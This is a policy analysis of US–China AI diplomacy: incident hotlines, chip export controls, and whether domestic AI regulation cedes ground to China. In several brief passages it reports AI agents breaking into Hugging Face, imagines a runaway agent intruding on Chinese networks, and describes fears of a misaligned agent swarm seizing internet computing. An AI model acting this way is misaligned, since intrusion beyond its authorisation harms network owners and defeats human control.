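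Trump and Xi also seemed to want different things from cooperation on AI. At the wider summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the US to stay ahead. An alert system suits that position because it leaves American developers free to build what they like. A rule on military AI would limit what a government could do, so it would better test whether the talks can produce restraint.

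### Did the November exchange take place?

Before the Shenzhen gathering, American officials had described a fairly ambitious agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting would advance the new dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Phoenix reported that the US would hold talks with China on "super intelligence" during the gathering.

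It is unclear whether they did. The Chinese readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and by early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate session. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or postponed the meeting. The two governments may also have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, which would satisfy the wording of both September texts. But the presidents also had to discuss trade and Taiwan, so they are unlikely to have compared methods for testing AI models.

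The atmosphere was friendly enough for a working session. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described the two presidents holding hands and hugging briefly, three days after the US announced a new chip rule. If the specialists did not meet, a general breakdown in relations was probably not the reason.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce are left for that meeting. Neither government has publicly announced an AI session there. The presidents could still use the summit to say who will run the incident channel, or to publish the military understanding that Bessent described.

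### Calls that went unanswered

The US and China have had direct lines before, but Chinese leaders have often not answered when Americans most wanted to talk. The two presidents agreed on a hotline in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The US called it an accident. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week.

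In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American diplomats could not get Chinese officials to take their calls.

By 2023 the two defence ministries had a secure line as well. On 4 February that year, the US shot down a Chinese balloon it said was used for spying, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the US had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

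The phone lines worked in all three cases. Chinese leaders may have needed time to agree on a position, especially in 1999 and 2001, because few officials would risk speaking for the leadership in a crisis. In 2023 the refusal was clearly deliberate. American officials tend to treat a hotline as a safety measure that both sides should use however bad relations are, but Chinese officials have often treated contact as something the other side has to earn. Chinese officials have also worried that reliable crisis lines would make American forces more willing to take risks near China's coast.

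Such lines have sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the US was not about to attack, because American intelligence had suggested that Chinese leaders feared it would. Li took the call, perhaps because nobody had yet died and he could learn something from it. Outsiders probably also hear more about failed calls than successful ones, since officials have little reason to publicise a crisis they prevented.

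### The line between Washington and Moscow

People often compare the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, using a pair of teleprinters rather than telephones. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be translated.

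The 1963 agreement was short but much more detailed than the three sentences on AI. It specified the equipment and the cable route. It also required each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators were on duty day and night and sent test messages every hour.

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the US was joining the war. The AI channel could help prevent a similar misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether the US government had sent them.

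A closer precedent for incident reports is the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could start a war. That gave officials a rough threshold for reporting, which the AI channel still lacks. The agreement did not cover power stations. The Soviet government admitted the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion only after a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. A government may want to hide an accident even when its neighbours urgently need to know about it.

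### Does the channel need trust first?

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called the New York meeting a success but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagreed about the alert system. In his view, it is enough for the two governments to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, even if they don't yet trust each other. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would then help them to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

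The Cold War supports Sun's view that rivals can build such a line. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs eight months after coming close to nuclear war, when they hardly trusted each other. China's record gives less reason to expect a rival to answer. China was vulnerable to escalation in 2001 and 2023 too, but its officials stayed silent for hours or refused to talk.

China may have a stronger reason to answer a call about an AI incident. An American defence secretary who calls after shooting down a balloon mainly wants to explain himself, whereas a warning that an AI agent is running out of control on Chinese computers would give Chinese officials information they need. Sun's argument is therefore more convincing for warnings about an ongoing danger than for calls to explain an incident that has already caused public anger.

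Even then, the receiver has to decide what to believe. If the US government tells Beijing that an intrusion came from a runaway agent, the message could be true, but a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. Details that Chinese engineers can check would help, such as the internet addresses the agent is using and how to block it. China could use them to protect its networks even if it still suspected the US. But the US might have to reveal what its model can do and which software flaws the model found, and officials may hesitate to give a rival that information.

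Harjani thinks the mechanism is an easily achievable way to build confidence, but he doubts that it will do much to reduce competition and asks whether the two governments will use it effectively. They could begin to find out before any crisis by naming the officials on duty, agreeing on a deadline for acknowledging messages and sending regular tests, as Washington and Moscow did. A missed reply to a test would be embarrassing but harmless, and would reveal a problem while there was still time to fix it.

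## Do chip controls prevent safety talks or help to bring them about?

The latest US limit on China's access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and talked about AI safety. Two opposing arguments about how such controls affect safety talks don't fit the events since 2022 very well. Some people argue that the controls convince Chinese officials that American talk of safety is a cover for containment, which makes China unwilling to cooperate. Others, including Treasury Secretary Bessent, argue that the controls protect an American lead, and that this lead is why China wants to talk at all.

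### Safety as a trap

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the chip controls and also tried to start AI talks with China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". In the same article, four people who attended the Geneva talks in May 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to export controls.

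The official accounts of Geneva fit that description. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that China had rebuked the US over "restrictions and pressure" on AI. The Chinese government's English version uses the harsher phrase "restrictions and repression".

Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that American safety proposals are meant to preserve the US lead, even if American officials are sincere. If both countries froze AI development, the US would stay ahead, so an American government that cared only about its lead might propose the same limits as one that feared a disaster. Chinese officials would have trouble telling which one they were dealing with.

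Chip policy could help the two countries hold safety talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. It is easier to check whether a chip export licence has been granted than whether officials mean what they say about shared risks.

By that test, the talks have not impressed many people in China. Before the September summit, the columnist Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on chips, according to Asia Times. He also thought that Trump was being friendly because of the midterm elections and that containment would become more obvious afterward. The US announced its remote-access rule 13 days after the election. Chen's prediction was good, although the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which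 broke the same month, may also explain the timing.

The US has often introduced new restrictions soon after steps toward cooperation with China. The October 2023 chip rule took effect two days after Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and the December 2024 controls followed the Lima statement on nuclear weapons by 16 days. In November 2026 the US announced the remote-access rule, which Bessent's department had helped write, six days after the speech in The Straits Times about exchanging testing methods with China. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Bessent was offering a partnership or trying to manage China as a rival.

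### Talking from a lead

Bessent sees no contradiction between staying ahead of China in AI and holding safety talks with it. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said it was "of utmost importance" for the US to stay ahead. He said the US lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails, and that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, he told Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) that the US "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks.

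He argues that China has a reason to accept limits because it is behind and the limits would also bind the US. He also argues that the US can negotiate because its lead means it need not fear that any small concession will let China overtake it.

The claim about the US is plausible, but a lead does not guarantee that Washington will want to talk. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. The US was already ahead, and policymakers would probably have been even less willing to talk if they had thought it was losing.

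Some evidence supports the claim about China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of top Chinese laboratories had also complained about their shortage of computing power, and some said they might never catch up. If they were right that the shortage was holding them back, the chip controls contributed to the leverage Bessent describes.

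But a weaker country may also agree to talks to slow the stronger one down. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under Obama as cases where Washington later decided that an agreement had put American companies at a disadvantage. Some people at Anthropic, which supports diplomacy, worry that Beijing could use its current position in the same way. Remler himself wants the US to approach talks with "clear-eyed expectations". Leverage might therefore lead to a meeting but not to an agreement that the US would want.

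Rivals can also negotiate without a clear leader. In 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the US in long-range missiles, the two countries signed their first treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Bessent may be right that China would refuse to talk if it were ahead, but nobody has seen China in that position.

Mythos could have brought China into talks in a different way, through the fear of American hacking tools that Lee described in DigiChina's forum. In her account, the American lead mattered mainly because it made the danger visible. Criminals with equally strong Chinese models would threaten Chinese networks too. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon and pose similar risks. If so, China would still have this reason to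 cooperate if the American lead shrank.

Chinese commentators say that Washington asked for talks out of fear, so each side can tell its own public that the other needed the talks more. That may make them easier to hold.

### Controls and talks since 2022

If controls drive China away, talks should stall after the US tightens them and recover after it loosens them. If pressure works, talks should follow tightening. Here are the main changes in US policy, with the official AI talks in the six months after each:

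| Date | Change in US policy | AI talks in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | **Tighter:** first AI chip rule | None held or planned |
| 17 October 2023 | **Tighter:** wider chip rule | Upgraded: the presidents agreed in November to start talks. The first session was delayed until the seventh month |
| 2 December 2024 | **Tighter:** limits on chipmaking tools and memory | None; a planned second session lapsed |
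| 15 January 2025 | **Tighter:** diffusion rule | None |
| April 2025 | **Tighter:** licences for Nvidia's H20 | None |
| July 2025 | **Looser:** promise to allow H20 sales | None |
| 30 September 2025 | **Tighter:** affiliates rule, which the US suspended in November | None |
| 8 December 2025 | **Looser:** Trump allows H200 sales | Upgraded: the presidents discussed a new AI dialogue in May |
| Mid-May 2026 | **Looser:** reported clearance of about ten H200 buyers | Upgraded: talks in New York, then a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
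| 31 May 2026 | **Tighter:** confirmation that licences cover Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Upgraded: the same talks, dialogue and channel |
| 16 November 2026 | **Tighter:** remote-access rule, in force on 19 November | The presidents discussed AI on 19 November; neither government has confirmed a specialist session. The six months end in May 2027 |

Excluding the latest rule, talks advanced within six months of two of the three loosenings and two of the seven tightenings. This tally appears to favor loosening, but it counts the September 2026 talks twice because they followed both the H200 clearances and a tightening two weeks later. The tally also depends on when the six months start, since the Geneva session took place within six months of the October 2023 rule taking effect but not of its announcement.

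Even so, chip controls do not always stop talks. Biden and Xi agreed to start them four weeks after the US widened its controls in 2023, and Trump and Xi discussed AI on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Loosening controls does not reliably start talks either, since ten months passed between the H20 decision and the Beijing summit. An American lead cannot be enough by itself to start talks. The US was ahead throughout these years, including all of 2025, when the two governments held no official AI talks.

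### Taiwan, a new president and Mythos

Other events probably explain more of the timing than chip policy does. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but this did not seem to end the AI talks. About six weeks later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Sullivan in Beijing, and the Chinese account of the meeting indicated that a second AI session would take place, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024).

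China publicly broke off contacts over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, but it does not appear to have publicly cancelled an AI meeting over a chip rule. This is probably the best evidence against the strong form of the containment argument, although there were very few AI meetings to cancel, and China could have delayed one quietly.

The second session never took place. Biden's team was running out of time, and a new chip control is an unlikely explanation because no major rule came between the August meeting and the US election in November.

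Trump's return then ended the effort. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they favoured a more laissez-faire approach and did not seem very interested. Fudan University says the second session was never put on the agenda after Trump took office. The five policy changes from December 2024 to September 2025 are poor evidence about China's willingness to talk, because Washington was hardly asking for talks.

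Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds an explanation for the end of the Geneva channel that is unrelated to chips. Diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, so it was not permanently based in an agency with both technical skill and authority over advanced models. When the administration changed, the channel ended, and so did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it.

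The Asia Society thinks both governments still have this problem. CAISI has the expertise to test models but cannot decide whether a company may release one. The Treasury has influence with the president but only a small staff to coordinate the many agencies involved. China also lacks an agency with clear power to assess the risks of frontier models. If the Asia Society is right, talks could fail even if the US lifted every chip control.

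Mythos most likely revived the safety talks in 2026. Before the May summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication with China on AI. OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face until July, so that incident cannot have started the revival, though it may have helped the two governments settle on a channel for reporting accidents.

Chinese attitudes to the risks had also changed since Geneva. Singer says China had begun to invest more in AI safety and Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the results were similar to his company's. Sullivan also thinks China's sense of urgency has risen. The main chip controls remained in force throughout, which suggests that Chinese officials had become more worried about AI rather than less angry about the controls.

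### What did the H20 and H200 buy?

If chips were traded for cooperation, it most likely happened on the two occasions when the US greatly loosened chip controls. The H20 decision of July 2025 brought no AI talks, and Lutnick said it was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets.

The H200 was a much bigger offer. By mid-May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, according to the Reuters report that Fudan University cites. If ten companies had bought the maximum, they would have received 750,000 chips. Because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, those chips would have provided about two-thirds more computing power than all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. But by late May Nvidia had not delivered any of them.

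Fudan's explanation is that Chinese officials disliked the terms. Because the chips had to pass through the US for testing, officials worried that someone could tamper with them or install a backdoor. They could also see the American government's share of the revenue as a tax on China's AI industry. According to Fudan, China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Allowing chip sales will not create much goodwill if Chinese officials consider the terms a bad deal.

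It is also doubtful that the US was offering chip concessions in exchange for safety cooperation. Trade Representative Greer said chip controls were not a major topic at the May summit. According to Lawder, Bessent said he did not know about the H200 clearances when asked, and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. If that is true, Bessent was discussing guardrails with China without knowing about the largest chip concession, so he could hardly have asked for anything in return for it.

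The two governments have never tried an explicit exchange of chips for safety commitments. Singer says the US rejected that idea in 2024 and should reject it again. One good reason to reject it is that China could use the chips for years after delivery but could abandon a promise to test its models at any time, and American officials might not notice. The US could reduce this risk by approving chips in small batches and stopping if China broke its word. But given how China treated the H20 and H200, Beijing might not want the chips enough to accept.

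### What can the talks cover?

Chip controls seem to affect what the US and China discuss more than whether they meet. The two governments met in Geneva as planned, but Singer says the US brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

That contrast may be too simple. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The Asia Society thinks the Geneva talks badly lacked technical expertise and criticises both governments for it. Even with better delegations, the dispute over chips would have taken up time, and China had little reason to discuss dangers it then considered remote.

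In 2026 the two governments made more progress by choosing subjects they could discuss without settling the chip dispute. In May Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments can support that without limiting their own armies or companies. They can also support an incident channel, because neither side has to reveal how much computing power it has.

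A limit on AI training would be much harder to agree on while the controls last. To verify a limit, each government would probably need to know how many advanced chips the other has and where they are. China would have to give that information to the country trying to cut off its supply. An honest list would include smuggled chips and could lead American investigators to the people who sold them. Chinese officials would have a strong reason to refuse even if they wanted the limit.

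Some American arguments for dialogue could also make China more guarded. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and where it is failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether the US wants to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would probably also lead Chinese officials who read it to send fewer engineers to the next talks.

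China views proposals to slow AI down with the same suspicion. Days before the New York talks in September, its foreign ministry pushed back on American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo. The Trump administration had also rejected those calls, so China's suspicion alone does not explain why a slowdown was not on the agenda.

Controls might add to the agenda by giving China something to ask for. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Beijing needed to "negotiate night and day" with friendly parts of Trump's team to stop further controls. Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule but also called for consultation. Neither Garcia Herrero nor the ministry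 suggested that China would offer AI safety commitments in return. Controls may therefore give Beijing a reason to keep talking to Trump without making it more willing to limit dangerous AI.

China kept AI safety and chip controls separate at the Shenzhen meeting, at least in public. Xinhua's account of the meeting covered AI safety but did not mention the new chip rule. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but expected no substantive change in relations. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in a commentary on the Geneva talks that governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. That seems right for the longer term, even though China kept the two subjects apart for a day.

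There have been too few talks to tell whether China would have agreed to more without the controls, or to less if the US had not been ahead. In most cases, the White House's interest in talking also changed at about the same time as its chip policy. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls after January. If Congress imposed them while the White House still wanted the dialogue, China's response would be easier to interpret. If China cancelled the next session, that would support the containment argument. If it instead sent people who test AI models and let them discuss their work, it would be hard to maintain that chip controls prevent cooperation on safety.

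## Does regulating AI at home help the rival?

Opponents of AI safety laws in the United States often say that such laws would slow American companies and let China take the technical lead. This argument also affects relations between the two countries, because a president who accepts it will be reluctant to offer Beijing limits on American AI development.

### Where the argument appears

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. OpenAI objected that the bill would slow innovation and said federal rules should protect America's edge in AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

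In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said heavy regulation would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Three weeks later the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which called AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy" and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

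Trump made the argument in September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He said the US was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that the government could add guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, as long as the US kept its edge. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that Trump said a day later that all the US needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

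Trump did not consistently apply the reasoning that winning is everything and so any rule that causes delay is unacceptable. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three.

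The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". If outside audits would make the US lose its lead, they would do so whether a law or a promise required them. The administration therefore seems to object more to legal enforcement than to the precautions.

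### Four premises

To count against a particular safety rule, the argument needs all of these to be true:

1. The rule slows American developers by a meaningful amount.
2. Chinese developers don't slow down as well.
3. The delay is long enough to use up the American lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents or misuse that the rule would prevent.

Whether regulating AI at home helps the rival depends on the rule. A two-year pause could help the rival even if a requirement to publish a safety plan would not.

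### What China requires of its own developers

China has regulated chatbots since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect, though people who accept the second premise sometimes assume that Chinese companies work without rules. Companies must assess the safety of any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots, and register it with the authorities. They treat registration as permission to launch. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

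A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to check for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming national unity. Other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. In testing, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject.

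The standard also tells developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass threshold for these dangers. The 2023 measures don't cover research or services unavailable to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a model with strong hacking abilities and use it internally without registering it.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible notices and hidden data in the file. The labels help combat fraud and fake news, and also help the government trace content it dislikes. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives frontier developers hardly any specific duties.

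The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, gives much more attention to severe risks. It discusses loss of human control, the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the dangers of open models. But it is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. China's binding rules are strictest about political content and much weaker on the dangers that worry most AI safety researchers.

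The rules have still delayed Chinese companies. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the authorities approved it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public nine months earlier. Chinese developers narrowed the gap in the following years despite having to register their products, so regulation does not seem to determine by itself which country leads.

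### What Chinese companies promise

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further in May 2024 by joining an international pledge to publish a plan for severe risks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, but it missed the deadline.

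The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) an F in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, in which no company scored above a C+. The institute cautioned that the index rewards public disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, and that China relies more on regulation than on self-governance. But limited disclosure can't fully explain the low grades. In CAISI's tests a year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused to build working software exploits.

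Moonshot provides the best example of restraint. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The sacrifice was modest. The model lost about a tenth of its score on one kind of task but still led all open-weight models in December. It also remained far better at hacking than the model it replaced. Moonshot then published the weights, so a skilled user could train the missing knowledge back in. Even so, few companies in either country have published a figure for what they gave up in a safety decision.

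### What American law requires

The American state laws deal more directly with severe risks. California's SB 53 was the first to take effect. The table compares it with the Chinese rules, two similar state laws and the three main federal proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compared the federal proposals in December.

| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers | Approval before release? |
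|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Assess and register public services, mostly for content | Yes, in practice |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Voluntary, September 2025 | Manage severe risks, including loss of control | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
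| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Undergo federal evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Submit advanced models to a federal regulator | Yes |
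| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, accept liability for unintended actions, obey any limits on capability growth | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |

China requires more of companies before they launch a chatbot than any American state does. The states focus more on catastrophic risks and require companies to disclose what they are doing about them. An American company could still face more total work, since it may have to comply with the rules of several states and foreign governments. A single federal law that barred separate state rules, known as preemption, would reduce that duplication, but critics worry that Congress would replace the state laws with something weaker.

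### How much do the rules cost?

No published study appears to have measured how much SB 53 has slowed frontier developers. The law lets a company release a model as soon as it has published the required documents, and the biggest developers were already writing similar ones. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of what they take in each year.

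Compliance staff might cost more. If a company hired 50 people to comply with the state laws and spent $500,000 on each, it would spend $25 million a year. That would be a serious expense for a company just above the threshold, at 5% of its revenue. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, and $25 million is about 0.015% of that. A cost this small for the largest companies can't decide a race with China, though it could help them against smaller American rivals.

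The European Commission made one of the few official estimates of compliance costs when it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add up to €7,500 more. The estimate was for ordinary products such as hiring software and did not cover delays in developing frontier AI.

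American AI progress did not visibly slow after SB 53 took effect. Amodei writes that progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Progress might have been even faster without the law, but a large effect would be easy to notice.

The MONITOR Act could matter more because companies would have to wait for approval. A 30-day review would use up about a third of the 93-day gap that Raschka found between the best public closed and open-weight models. But a company could keep working on its next model during the review, so its research lead would not necessarily shrink. The first premise looks weak for the existing state laws, plausible for a slow approval system and plainly true for a deliberate slowdown.

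### The case for slowing down

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" the automated development of AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then suggested ways the US could start alone. One option would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish, leaving little for making models more capable. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

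Amodei endorsed a slowdown on 12 September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, so its development could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

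His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts get the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid a deal.
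- **Global coordination:** the US and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and attack. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these problems. He still does not propose stopping AI training.

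Amodei nevertheless accepts much of the "China will win" argument. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

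### How much time does a lead buy?

If China doesn't slow down, the US can gain only as much time for safety work as it has lead, which is why Amodei combines a slowdown with chip controls. Suppose the US is six months ahead and halves its pace of progress while China continues at full speed. The US loses half a month of its lead every month, so China catches up after a year. In that year the US has made six months' worth of progress, so it has gained six extra months for safety work. If the US slowed down less, China would take longer to catch up, but the extra time would still total six months.

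Most estimates put the US lead at three to nine months, which is too short to cover the year or two that Amodei wants for a slowdown. The third premise is therefore true of his slowdown if the US acts alone and nothing slows China.

But China might slow too. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. If this reduced China's pace by a quarter in the example, China would need two years to catch up, and the US would gain a full year for safety work. Nobody knows how much China would slow, but it would not stop, because its developers also do original research. The more Chinese progress depends on American work, the weaker the second premise becomes.

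Tighter chip controls are another way to slow China. Amodei believes his proposed measures could widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). A wider lead might make a longer American slowdown safe, but it would also give Beijing a strong reason to see the slowdown as part of a plan to keep China behind.

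The remaining possibility is an agreement. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a guide for general readers, argues that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work and sets out ways for the two countries to verify a mutual one. Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would sign a deal that left it permanently in second place. Their doubt poses a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which offers China coordination but is meant to preserve the American lead. Salib and Goldstein want the US to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, but such a threat could easily backfire, since China has answered some earlier American pressure with restrictions of its own.

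### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Amodei supports the fourth premise by arguing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take the risks that American companies were carefully avoiding, and could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules for it, and that democracies should do so.

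Bauschard agrees that the US can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country with a few months' lead on a benchmark still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers to field drones, and its rival will be working on defences. Bauschard also points out that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI might escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that it will obey the government that owns it.

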